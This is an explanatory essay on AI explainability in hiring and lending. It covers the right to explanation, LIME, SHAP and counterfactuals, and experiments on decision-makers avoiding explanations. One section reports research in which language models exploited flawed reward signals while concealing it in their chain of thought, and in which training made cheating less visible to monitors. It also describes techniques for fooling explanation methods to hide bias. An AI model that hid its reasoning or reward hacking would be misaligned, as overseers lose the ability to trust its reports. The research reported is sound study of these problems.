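Vredenburgh's proposal is harder to carry out, and the obvious objection is its cost. A short explanation may leave out what someone needs to correct a mistake, but tailoring one to every applicant could be too expensive. She answers that institutions owe people a general description of the rules and free access to an expert who can help them use it.

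Sometimes a general description of how an algorithm works is enough. To detect welfare fraud, the Australian government used an algorithm that spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. It therefore assigned income to seasonal workers in periods when they had earned little or nothing, and many of them were sent mistaken debt notices. After campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without detailed information about their own case.

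B would get less from this right than its name suggests. Vredenburgh leaves open whether most hiring decisions require an explanation. She considers a single employer's decision less serious than a refusal of credit, and points out that US discrimination law requires employers to justify a hiring practice once a troubling pattern appears. *No right to an explanation* goes further, arguing that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation.

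In the abstract of a later talk, *What should we explain with explainable AI?*, Vredenburgh also writes that, at least in consumer credit, the right to explanation "seems to be objectionably inegalitarian". People with more time, education and money can presumably do more with the same explanation from a bank. Free expert help would reduce that advantage, but somebody would have to pay for it.

### What drove the grade and whether it was right

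A causal account of an output identifies what produced it, while a justification gives reasons to think the output is right. In Robbins's chess example, he moves a piece because the board will look more balanced, and the move happens to be the best one available. His reason explains the move but doesn't justify it, so the good result is no reason to take his advice on the next move.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, describe the same difference in terms of motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John thinks he may have caught a disease that spreads through blood, so he donates blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it. His wish to be tested fully explains the donation, but it is a bad reason for it, because he could have had a test at his doctor's without putting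 anyone else at risk.

In the hiring case, the table of weights and the counterfactual are both causal accounts, but neither gives any reason to think that someone with a gap would make a worse supervisor.

To make an ethical decision, the manager needs that reason. She might argue that supervisors who have been away need retraining in safety procedures. The table doesn't show whether this is true or whether a week's course would solve the problem, so she would have to find out. Even if a course wouldn't solve it, she would have to decide for herself whether it is fair to hold a maternity leave against somebody.

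A statistical connection wouldn't be enough either. Even if the vendor shows that supervisors with gaps received lower ratings in the past, their managers may have rated them unfairly. And even if the prediction is accurate, using it may be wrong. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, the model that used gender and nationality was the more accurate one.

The written rationale at least uses the language of justification when it calls A "the safer appointment", but it only asserts that continuity makes A safer. Babic and colleagues are sceptical of automating justifications at all, because the facts that a model learns from can't determine which ethical principle should take priority. If they are right, a better display could help the manager with her moral reasoning but couldn't replace it.

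They conclude that people need a right to a justification, including in hiring, and that a right to an explanation is irrelevant. They compare this to an appeals court, which reviews whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound and doesn't try to discover what actually caused her decision. They also argue that the usual explanation tools can't show what caused a model's output, as they are supposed to, because they approximate a complex model with a simpler one.

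This goes too far for hiring. Babic and colleagues allow an exception for a judge who took a bribe, because the real cause of the ruling then matters however good the written opinion is. Discrimination is much more like the bribe than like an ordinary difference between a judge's motives and her opinion. Suppose A holds a safety certificate that B lacks, and the grader never received this information. The company could cite the certificate to justify hiring A, but B's employment gap would still have determined the recommendation, and the next woman back from maternity leave would lose points for the same reason.

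So the manager also needs the causal account, because without it she may not notice that there is anything to justify. Robbins holds a similar view, that an explanation should give the considerations that contributed to a result so that a person can judge whether those considerations justify it.

### Whether tested accuracy is enough

If explanations are mainly a way to avoid bad outcomes, a company could skip them and test the outcomes instead. The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) recounts London's argument that doctors often lack a theory of why a treatment works, and that patients suffer if hospitals choose a less accurate system because it is easier to explain. Babic and colleagues use the example of paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although researchers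 still don't fully understand how it relieves pain.

Some critics have called a preference for interpretable medical AI a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't, and that designers have reason to take this preference into account, since an accurate system can't help patients if doctors ignore it.

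Buijsman has a stronger reply, because he accepts for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter. When a person makes the final choice, a more accurate AI does not always lead to more accurate decisions. He cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates with help from an AI. Recruiters whose AI was right 85% of the time spent less time on the task, clicked less and did worse than those whose AI was right 75% of the time. The logistics company's supervisors could therefore make worse decisions with a more accurate grader.

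This is good evidence that accuracy isn't enough, but it doesn't show that explanations would have helped the recruiters. Buijsman concedes that today's explanations typically fall short of what he wants from them. He also notes that studies have found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, so a hospital or an employer may not have to choose between them as often as London's argument suggests.

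The argument from accuracy is also weaker in hiring than in medicine. If an AI flags a mole as malignant, a biopsy can settle the question. But if the company doesn't hire B, it will never learn how she would have performed as a supervisor, and what counts as a good supervisor depends partly on what the company values. A test could establish how well the grader predicts past ratings, but not whether those ratings were fair.

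### Finding discrimination in the results

Krishnan, another critic whom Buijsman discusses, argues that explanations aren't needed to prevent discrimination. A company can compare outcomes across groups, find a bias and correct it without being able to explain individual grades.

US regulators already use outcomes in this way. Vredenburgh describes a rule of thumb under which a hiring procedure is suspect if a protected group's selection rate is 80% or less of the highest group's rate. If the logistics company hired 20 of every 100 men who applied and 14 of every 100 women, the women's rate would be 70% of the men's, and the company would have to justify its procedure.

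This suits an auditor, but it needs a lot of decisions, and a company that appoints three supervisors a year would take a very long time to produce a clear pattern. It can also miss what happened to B, because a grader could penalise maternity leave but favour women on some other input, and so select men and women at the same rate.

When a disparity appears, someone still has to find out why. Babic and colleagues imagine a clinic that treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak and refuses Black patients four times as often as White patients. The clinic may be able to defend its rule if the White patients really are sicker, but probably not if its tests miss illness in Black patients. The refusal rates are the same in both cases, so the clinic can't judge its rule without knowing what caused the disparity.

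### Decisions that AI perhaps shouldn't make

Robbins argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, whoever or whatever makes it. He therefore thinks principles of explicability are wrong to attach the duty to explain to the decision-maker. When his daughter hits her brother, he wants to know why, but when she suddenly starts dancing, he is happy with a shrug. It would be silly to demand that children be "explicable" in general.

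He would therefore accept an unexplainable system that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The system is 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. If it misses a case, he says, the caller is no worse off than without it. He acknowledges a worry that operators might stop listening for signs themselves, and a miss could then do harm.

Robbins sees a catch-22 in using machine learning for decisions that do need an explanation, such as refusing a loan. An explanation is useful only to someone who can tell acceptable considerations from unacceptable ones. But anyone who already knows the acceptable considerations could write them into an ordinary program and wouldn't need machine learning. He concludes that machine learning shouldn't make these decisions.

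Babic and colleagues reply that people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much each should count. For example, a law school might agree to admit students based only on their college grades and admissions test scores, and use machine learning to find the combination that picks out the most talented applicants.

The hiring case suggests another reply, which is that recognising a bad reason is much easier than listing every good one. The manager may have no complete theory of what makes a good supervisor and still know that maternity leave shouldn't count against anybody. An explanation could help her apply that knowledge to a model that learned its own rules.

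Buijsman offers a compromise that would let companies keep opaque systems for some purposes. He thinks the person in charge must be able to explain the final decision without referring to the AI, which rules out most arrangements where the AI effectively decides and a human checks. For instance, the manager could write her own assessment of both applicants and then have the AI point out relevant experience she had missed. She would know her reasons because she had worked them out herself. This would take her longer than checking a grade, so the company would lose some of the time savings it bought the grader for.

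### Whether people meet the same standard

Human minds are opaque too. Peters (2024) points out in *Living with Uncertainty* that irrelevant features can unconsciously influence how scientists classify things, and that it can still be rational to trust those scientists. If so, the possibility alone that an AI used an irrelevant feature isn't enough reason to distrust it. Peters is writing about science, but the point also applies to the manager. If she had chosen from the CVs alone, she might have counted the gap against B without realising it, and she would have had no table in which she could notice it.

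The best response is to demand reasons from people as well as from AI systems. Vredenburgh's argument applies to any institution that is opaque to the people under it. Her opening example is Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the court never tells the accused man what he is charged with. UK guidance already expects employers to record their reasons when they discipline staff.

She thinks the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, partly because software can identify the criteria behind an algorithm's result with little effort. That argument depends on how well the software works. Another reason for strictness is that a vendor may sell the same biased grader to hundreds of employers, while a biased manager affects only the applicants that manager sees.

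### Answering for a decision and changing it

To make somebody answerable, an explanation has to link the result to a person. In B's case, that could be any of the people who included employment gaps in the vendor's model, bought the grader for the company, or followed it as manager. An explanation that attributes the result to "the system" makes it easy for each of them to blame the others.

Asking the manager for a justification would give B and the company something definite to examine. Babic and colleagues see this as a check on power. A decision-maker can make up a justification, but others can scrutinise it once she has given it. Having to give reasons may also make her stop and think before she decides.

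They suggest that giving reasons can affirm the dignity of a person who loses out, even if nothing else changes. This is hard to test, because B might feel better after a kind but untrue letter. Her satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that the company respected her, and Babic and colleagues warn against justifications that only placate people.

Increased trust is a similarly poor measure of an explanation. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating donor organs that is fair except that it penalises patients who drive red sports cars. Anyone who understood the algorithm would rightly trust it less. The row about employment gaps should likewise make the manager more suspicious of the grader, but a company that judged explanations by whether they increased trust would count that as a failure.

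Even an explanation that gives B everything she needs won't help her if nobody will reconsider the decision. Vredenburgh acknowledges that people who learn why the state refused them benefits can't overturn the refusal without an appeals process, although an appeals process is also useless to people who don't know whether to appeal. The manager can be in much the same position if she sees what is wrong with the 64 but has no authority to depart from it.

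Vredenburgh adds that when people have very few routes to something they need, creating more routes may be better than explaining the rules of the existing ones. For example, the logistics company could promote some supervisors from its warehouse staff on the recommendation of people who have worked with them, so that an applicant's prospects don't depend entirely on one grader.

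## How explanations are made and whether they match the model

Applicant B can contest the reason for her 64 only if the company gives her the real one, so it matters whether an explanation is faithful to the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is whether an explanation seems coherent and understandable to people.

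If the grader simply added up points, the table of weights for Applicants A and B would show how it calculated their grades. A neural network or a combination of hundreds of decision trees contains no such table, so a separate program has to estimate one, usually by running altered applications through the model and recording how the grades change.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). The method needs no access to the inside of a model. To explain B's grade, the software would go through these steps:

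1. Make several thousand copies of B's application and change each one at random, for example by lowering the interview score or shortening the employment gap.
2. Run every copy through the grader and record the grade.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the more closely it resembles B's real application.
4. Fit a simple model to these grades, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, so that it is most accurate for the copies closest to B.
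5. Read the explanation off the simple model's weights.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the grader, π is the weight for closeness to B, L is the weighted error of g as an imitation of f, and Ω is a penalty for complexity that keeps the explanation short.

The user typically sees a bar chart. According to *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2021), a bar's colour shows whether an input counts for or against the prediction, and its length shows how much. Each LIME weight applies to a single case, although the bars look like the results of an ordinary regression, whose coefficients describe relationships across all the data. An employment gap could lower B's score by eight points but have no effect on the score of an applicant with twenty years' experience.

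Step 3 is the weak point because someone has to decide how similar a copy must be to count. Say the grader takes off 12 points for any gap longer than three months, and B's gap lasted a year. If the copies that count all have gaps of between ten and fourteen months, they all lose the same 12 points, so the simple model gives the gap a weight of zero. If their gaps range from none to two years, the simple model gives the gap a clearly negative weight. Both results describe the grader correctly within their range, but only the second is useful to B.

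### SHAP

SHAP rests on a much older idea. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its members according to what each one contributes. Lundberg and Lee applied it to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The inputs are the team, and the winnings are the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. The method reveals the inputs one at a time, notes how far each one moves the expected score, and averages over every possible order:

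φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is input i's share, n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Suppose an early version of the grader used only two inputs, interview score and sex, and gave a male applicant 80.

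| Known inputs | Expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Interview only | 60 |
| Sex only | 50 |
| Both | 80 |

There are two possible orders. If the interview comes first, it adds 20 points (40 to 60) and sex then adds another 20 (60 to 80). If sex comes first, it adds 10 (40 to 50) and the interview then adds 30 (50 to 80). The interview's share is the average of 20 and 30, which is 25. The share for sex is the average of 20 and 10, which is 15.

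The two shares add up to 40, the difference between the baseline and the applicant's score of 80. Shapley values always add up in this way, and an input that never changes the score always gets a value of zero, but LIME guarantees neither property.

Even so, the 15 is easy to misread. A good interview alone adds 20 points and being a man alone adds 10, but together they add 40, so 10 points come from the combination. SHAP splits those 10 points equally between the two inputs. With his sex unknown, the man's expected score is 60, but a manager who sees "sex: +15" might think he would have scored 65 if the grader had ignored his sex.

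The calculation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Twenty inputs form more than a million groups, so for most models the software has to sample them or use shortcuts that depend on the type of model.

### Counterfactual explanations

To produce a counterfactual explanation, software searches for the smallest change to an application that flips the output. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, describe this as finding a point close to the original case but on the other side of the model's decision boundary. When the output is a number, somebody has to set a threshold, which for B is Applicant A's 71. The version that Wachter and colleagues proposed looks for an altered application x′ that minimises

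λ (f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′)

where y is the target score, d measures how far x′ is from the real application x, and λ sets how strongly the search insists on reaching the target.

B needs eight more points to pass A. Without the long gap, she would have had 76. She would also have passed A, with 72, if her interview had earned 20 points instead of 12. Which change counts as the "smallest" depends on how d weighs months of leave against interview marks, and the vendor chooses that weighting. The company could therefore truthfully tell B that she needed a better interview and never mention the gap.

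One big advantage of counterfactuals is that anyone with access to the grader can check them. If the company tells B that she would have scored 76 without the gap, an auditor can submit the same application without the gap and see whether it scores 76.

Almost all counterfactual methods return a single altered case, but some newer ones return a range for each input, such as "a gap of nought to three months". Röber and colleagues use an experiment with house prices to test whether people find these ranges more useful. They also cite a finding that only 7% of papers proposing a counterfactual method include any evaluation with users.

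### Written rationales

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the text so far. If someone asks why it recommended Applicant A, that text includes the recommendation, and the model continues with the sort of reasons people give for such a recommendation. These may be the reasons that led to the recommendation, but the process doesn't guarantee that they are.

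The problem is worse if one system grades the applicants and a language model only writes up the result. The language model may then have only two CVs and two grades to work from. A vendor could improve on this by giving it the SHAP weights to put into prose. That ties the rationale to the grader, but any fault in the weights would carry over into the prose, and the language model might introduce a euphemism such as "continuity".

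### The same bias under a neutral name

If the two-input example used "no career gap" instead of sex and kept the same four scores, the same arithmetic would give the explanation "interview +25, no career gap +15". If nearly all the long gaps in the company's records belonged to women, the 15 points would go to almost the same people as before. The explanation would be perfectly faithful to the model, but it would look harmless because it doesn't mention sex.

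No method that examines only the model can fix this, because the link between career gaps and sex is a fact about the applicants and their society, and isn't stored anywhere in the grader. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) lists other common proxies: postcodes for race, the length of a credit history for age and the university someone attended for gender.

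Goyal and colleagues built both kinds of bias into models for a lending experiment. They added either the borrower's gender or a university, which was sometimes a women's college, to loan profiles from the website Prosper. They trained the models with outcomes they had skewed against women or against people from women's colleges. The explanations had a bar labelled "gender" for one model and "university" for the other, and only the "gender" explanations helped participants notice the unfairness.

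An auditor can make SHAP reflect the connection by adding each applicant's sex to the data, but this has a drawback. Suppose the grader gives 80 to anyone without a long gap and 60 to anyone with one, and ignores everything else. Half the applicants are women. Half of the women have a long gap, as do a tenth of the men. The average score is then 78 for men, 70 for women and 74 overall. A woman with a long gap gets 60, which is 14 below the overall average.

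SHAP has to put something in place of the inputs it treats as unknown. If it draws each one independently from other applicants, the gap accounts for all 14 points and sex for none. If it respects the relationships between inputs, then learning that the applicant is a woman already lowers the expected score from 74 to 70. The shares come out as −12 for the gap and −2 for sex. This second answer hints at the discrimination, but it also blames an input that the grader never received. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) named the choice in the title of their paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*

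It would be simpler for the auditor to check how well the inputs predict sex. If they predict it well, deleting the employment gap may not help much, because the model can pick up some of the same information from part-time work or the dates on a CV.

### When methods disagree

For the same grader and application, LIME could give B's gap a weight of zero, SHAP could give it minus eight, and a counterfactual could point to her interview. None of the three is wrong, because each describes something different about the grader.

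Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that such conflicts are common in practice. The six feature attribution methods they compared often disagreed about which inputs were most important, and even about whether an input counted for or against a prediction. The data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to choose between the results, and some used the method they liked best.

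A company with three defensible explanations can pick the one least likely to lead to a complaint, which weakens the EU Court of Justice's demand for the procedure and principles "actually applied". A rule requiring the company to choose its explanation method before it knows the result would limit this.

### Explanations built to mislead

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) examined how a dishonest company could make an unfair model look fair by explaining it selectively, a practice they call fairwashing.

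Suppose the grader recommends 60 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women. The vendor looks for a short rule to summarize the grader, and finds one that makes the same recommendations except that it drops ten of the men and adds ten women, so it recommends 50 of each. The rule agrees with the grader on 180 of the 200 applicants, so the vendor can call it 90% accurate, even though the other 20 applicants account for all of the discrimination. Aïvodji and colleagues wrote software to search for rules like this. On data about incomes and reoffending, it found some that closely imitated an unfair model but looked much fairer.

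In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed how to build a discriminatory classifier whose bias these explanation methods often fail to reveal. Both methods test a model on altered cases, many of which don't look like real people, because changing inputs independently can produce a 22-year-old with fifteen years of experience. The researchers added a detector to tell realistic cases from artificial ones. Their classifier discriminated when a case looked real, in one test by judging defendants on race alone, but used an irrelevant input when a case looked artificial. LIME's explanations then usually ranked the irrelevant input first. SHAP was harder to fool, but its explanations often concealed the bias too.

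Later attacks are simpler. SHAP compares each person with a background sample of other people. In *Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2023), Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues showed that a company could shrink the weight SHAP assigns to a sensitive input by choosing that sample carefully, without changing the model. Counterfactuals can also be manipulated. In 2021, Slack and colleagues trained models whose counterfactuals seemed to require similar changes from two groups, but a tiny adjustment to one group's applications revealed a much easier way for that group to be approved.

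These demonstrations by researchers don't show that any employer has done this, but they do mean that an auditor shouldn't accept explanations the company generated itself. The fairwashed rule would mislead someone who read only the rule, but not someone who counted how many men and women the grader recommended.

### Rudin's case for simple models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks companies should stop generating separate explanations for serious decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, a reader can't know whether their case is in the other 10%.

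Errors like this can also make a model look biased when it may not be. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, was biased against Black defendants. As part of its analysis, ProPublica fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores, and that model depended on race. Rudin objects that this doesn't show that COMPAS itself depends on race once age and criminal history are properly taken into account. Outsiders can't settle the question because the formula is secret.

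Her alternative is a model short enough to read. One example predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no new arrest for anyone else. On the Florida data that ProPublica used, this rule was about as accurate as COMPAS, whose full questionnaire has more than 130 items. A defence lawyer can also see that the rule uses sex and age, and can object.

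Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as ages, test scores and numbers of earlier offences. When outcomes are hard to predict, many models tend to be about equally accurate, and if there are enough of them, one is likely to be simple. People who can read a model also find errors in the data, and correcting these can make the next version more accurate.

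The OECD's warning that explainability can reduce accuracy therefore applies least to systems like the grader in the hiring case. With a handful of inputs and the records of perhaps a few hundred supervisors, a complex model would find little that a scoring sheet missed. The sheet would show the deduction for long gaps before anybody applied, but someone would still have to know that most of those gaps are maternity leave.

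Rudin admits that good simple models take more computing effort and expertise to build. A vendor may also struggle to charge much for such a simple rule. She has less evidence for images and free text, where a single pixel or word means little. If the vendor replaces the grader with a language model that reads whole CVs and interview transcripts, its calculation will be too long to write on a sheet of paper, so the manager will have to rely on the reasons the model writes.

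### Whether a language model's reasoning can be trusted

Many current language models write a chain of thought, or reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer. This looks more promising than a rationale written afterwards because the answer can depend on the reasoning, though it can also depend on things the reasoning leaves out.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' chains of thought mention what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek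 R1's in 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones.

In a second test, the researchers trained models on tasks where an obvious flaw in the scoring gave credit for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in most tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) found similar results in hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, they had language models screen job applicants. When they added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by race and gender by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models could infer these characteristics from clues such as the college on a CV, but their written reasoning showed no sign of this. The bias ran in the opposite direction from B's case, but a manager reading the reasoning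 would have been equally unable to detect it.

These models are old by late 2026 standards, but the problem persists in newer ones. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not disclose rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

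Anyone judging this model by its reasoning would have concluded that it was cheating less. The run was small and not part of any product. But in a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. Similarly, if a hiring vendor trained its model never to write about maternity leave, the leave might disappear from the model's rationales but continue to lower women's grades.

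A model's reasoning can become misleading even when training doesn't penalize its content. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from writing very differently from how it wrote before. The model learned to cheat, but its chain of thought described genuinely solving the problem. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds another cause, training that rewards the wrong thing.

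OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. It bases this on two abilities that make the reasoning less informative, though OpenAI calls them imperfect measures. The first is solving problems without writing any reasoning down, which improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text and with some changes in its design. The second is controlling what the reasoning contains, which can increase with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and with training on text that other models wrote.

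OpenAI's Astra model already fits this pattern. According to its system card, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, its chain of thought contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover argues that all the leading companies should publish how much their models can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done.

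There is some evidence that training can make reasoning easier to monitor again. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for reasoning that carries information about its own output. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, for example because earlier training had compressed it. The reasoning became easier to monitor in all three. But reasoning can be informative about an answer and still omit one of its causes, as when "A offers more continuity" predicts very well that the model will recommend A but doesn't mention maternity leave.

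The vendor can test a rationale without trusting the model's prose. It could take the leave out of B's application, change nothing else, and run the comparison many times with both versions. If the model recommends A equally often either way, the leave didn't decide the recommendation. If the model starts to recommend B once the leave is removed, then the leave was the deciding factor, even if the rationale gave a different reason.

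## Whether decision-makers open and understand explanations

Suppose the vendor has tested its explanations, and the table of weights for Applicants A and B correctly reports what the grader did. The manager still has to open the table, read as far as the row on employment gaps and understand it. Experiments suggest that many people would fail at one of these steps, either because they are in a hurry or because they would rather not know.

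### A free explanation that most people skipped

Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had online participants act as loan officers for a private US lender. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*, puts their number at 2,512. The participants reviewed pairs of requests for $10,000 from unemployed people who needed money for living expenses, with profiles that included income, family size, race and gender. In each pair, an AI labelled one borrower low risk, with a predicted chance of default below 10%, and the other high risk, with a predicted chance above 90%.

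The loans were real. Under the preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), a participant's answers would decide the two borrowers' loans only if those answers were selected at random. Anyone who failed a question about this rule was left out of the analysis.

Participants could follow the AI and approve one loan, or override it and approve both. Chan's plan and Rand's article describe the choice this way, but *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a single loan to allocate between the two borrowers.

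Chan randomly varied how participants earned their bonus. According to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the research, one group received a fixed $0.50 and the other received $1.00 if the loan was repaid. The second group therefore benefited from repayment, as the lender did, and had a reason to turn down the high-risk borrower.

When they had the choice, about 80% of participants looked at the AI's risk prediction, but only about 45% looked at the explanation for it. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to want the prediction, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. This gap in avoidance was about 10 points in a version that drew attention to the explanation's use for checking fairness.

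In another version, Chan removed the borrowers' race and gender and told participants whether each borrower's phone number was odd or even. The explanation could no longer reveal discrimination, and the gap between the two pay groups almost disappeared. The gap also shrank when Chan described the explanation as purely financial.

### Moral wiggle room

Economists use the term "moral wiggle room" for the freedom to act selfishly without knowing for certain that the act is selfish. It comes from a game that Dana, Weber and Kuang published in 2007. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, ran it online with these payments:

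| | If the players' interests conflict | If their interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | You get 60¢, the other player 10¢ | You get 60¢, the other player 50¢ |
| Option B | You get 50¢, the other player 50¢ | You get 50¢, the other player 10¢ |

The decision-maker knows that A pays her more but doesn't know which column applies, though she can find out for free before choosing. When Exley and Kessler told people that their interests conflicted with another person's, about a third chose A. When people could decide whether to find out, about two-thirds chose not to, and more than half of the people whose interests did conflict chose A. Many people would apparently take the extra ten cents only if they could avoid knowing what it cost someone else.

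A loan officer whose pay depends on borrowers repaying is in a similar position. If she follows the AI without opening the explanation, she can tell herself that the other borrower was simply a bad risk. That becomes harder once she has read that the borrower's race raised the risk score. A loan officer on fixed pay has less need for an excuse, because approving both borrowers doesn't reduce her pay.

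This behaviour is common outside lending. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined experiments with 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they were given it.

### Effort, distraction and other reasons for not looking

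People also skip information when they gain nothing from ignorance. Exley and Kessler tested this by having the decision-maker choose between payments to two other people, and more than half of the online participants still didn't look. By this measure, a wish to look good, even to oneself, accounted for only 19% to 34% of the avoidance in the original game. *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (2023), the journal version of the paper, has data from 6,421 people and reaches the same conclusion.

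The design of the screen affected how many people skipped the information. In a version where decision-makers earned the same whatever they did, 47% skipped it when they could go straight to choosing A or B, but only 25% declined it when they first had to say whether they wanted it. Exley and Kessler suggest that laziness, inattention and confusion may explain much of the difference.

Most people who skipped the explanation in Chan's experiment probably did so for ordinary reasons like these. If the two pay groups were the same size, as Chan planned, and 55% of people skipped the explanation overall, then about 51% of those on fixed pay skipped it, compared with 59% of those whose bonus depended on repayment. The bonus would account for only about a seventh of the skipping in the second group.

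Chan's explanation is that some people avoided finding out about discrimination because they stood to profit from it. This fits the results better than the alternatives, because the gap mostly disappeared when Chan replaced race and gender with phone numbers. Effort is a poor explanation, since reading about phone numbers is no easier than reading about gender. If people paid on repayment had just been concentrating on the risk score and forgotten about everything else, the gap should have remained. They may not have been protecting their self-image, though, and may just have disliked having to choose between their bonus and a borrower.

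These two causes need different remedies. If the hiring manager skips the table because it is behind a small link, the company can show it on the main screen or ask whether she wants to see it before she can choose a candidate. If she skips it because her bonus depends on filling posts quickly, a better screen may not be enough, and the company may need to change the bonus.

### When the explanation showed that race and gender counted

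Chan also planned to show some participants an explanation without their having to ask. People who choose to open an explanation may already care more about fairness, so Chan couldn't measure the explanation's effect from their decisions alone.

The explanations came in three versions. The first described in general terms how the AI predicted risk. The second also used SHAP values to show how much each of the borrower's financial details contributed to the prediction. The third added SHAP values for race and gender.

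When the explanation showed that race and gender had raised the risk score, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the borrowers equally. Altiorem also reports this as a 40.6% increase, which implies that the share rose from about 18% to about 26%. So about three-quarters of the participants who saw this explanation didn't override the AI.

The result was the same after Chan accounted for how accurate participants expected the AI to be, so they seem to have objected to the basis of the recommendation rather than thought the prediction was wrong. Approving both loans treats the borrowers equally, but if the AI's estimates were right, it also means lending to somebody with more than a 90% chance of default. Whether that is more ethical depends on how much unequal treatment should matter compared with the lender's likely loss.

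The explanation in Chan's experiment explicitly named race and gender. The hiring manager's table has a row for employment gaps. In the lending experiment by Goyal and colleagues, explanations that named only a proxy for a protected trait didn't help people notice the unfairness, so she might react less strongly than Chan's participants even if she read every row.

### Punishing people who chose not to know

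Chan also asked participants to judge one another. Each could reduce another participant's bonus by up to $10, paying one cent for every dollar removed. They made this decision for three situations: the other person knew that the AI took race into account, didn't know, or could have found out and chose not to.

Participants took away an average of 13.3% of the earnings of people who accepted a biased recommendation and whose pay depended on repayment. Penalties were 51.0% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender affected the risk score. Ignorance may make a decision easier to live with, but it is a bad defence if other people learn that it was deliberate. Punishing someone cost participants almost nothing, so these penalties are better evidence of disapproval than of how far people would go to enforce fairness.

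The logistics company could use this by having its software record whether the manager opened the table before she rejected Applicant B. If she knew that an auditor would check, she could no longer protect herself by not looking. She might open the table and close it again without reading it, so the software would have to record more than a click.

### Missing the point of an explanation

A second experiment removed the conflict between money and fairness. Under its registered plan, *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025), participants predict whether a past applicant repaid a loan, and earn more if they are right. An AI has labelled the applicant "high default risk", and participants can buy a one-line explanation that names the main feature behind the label.

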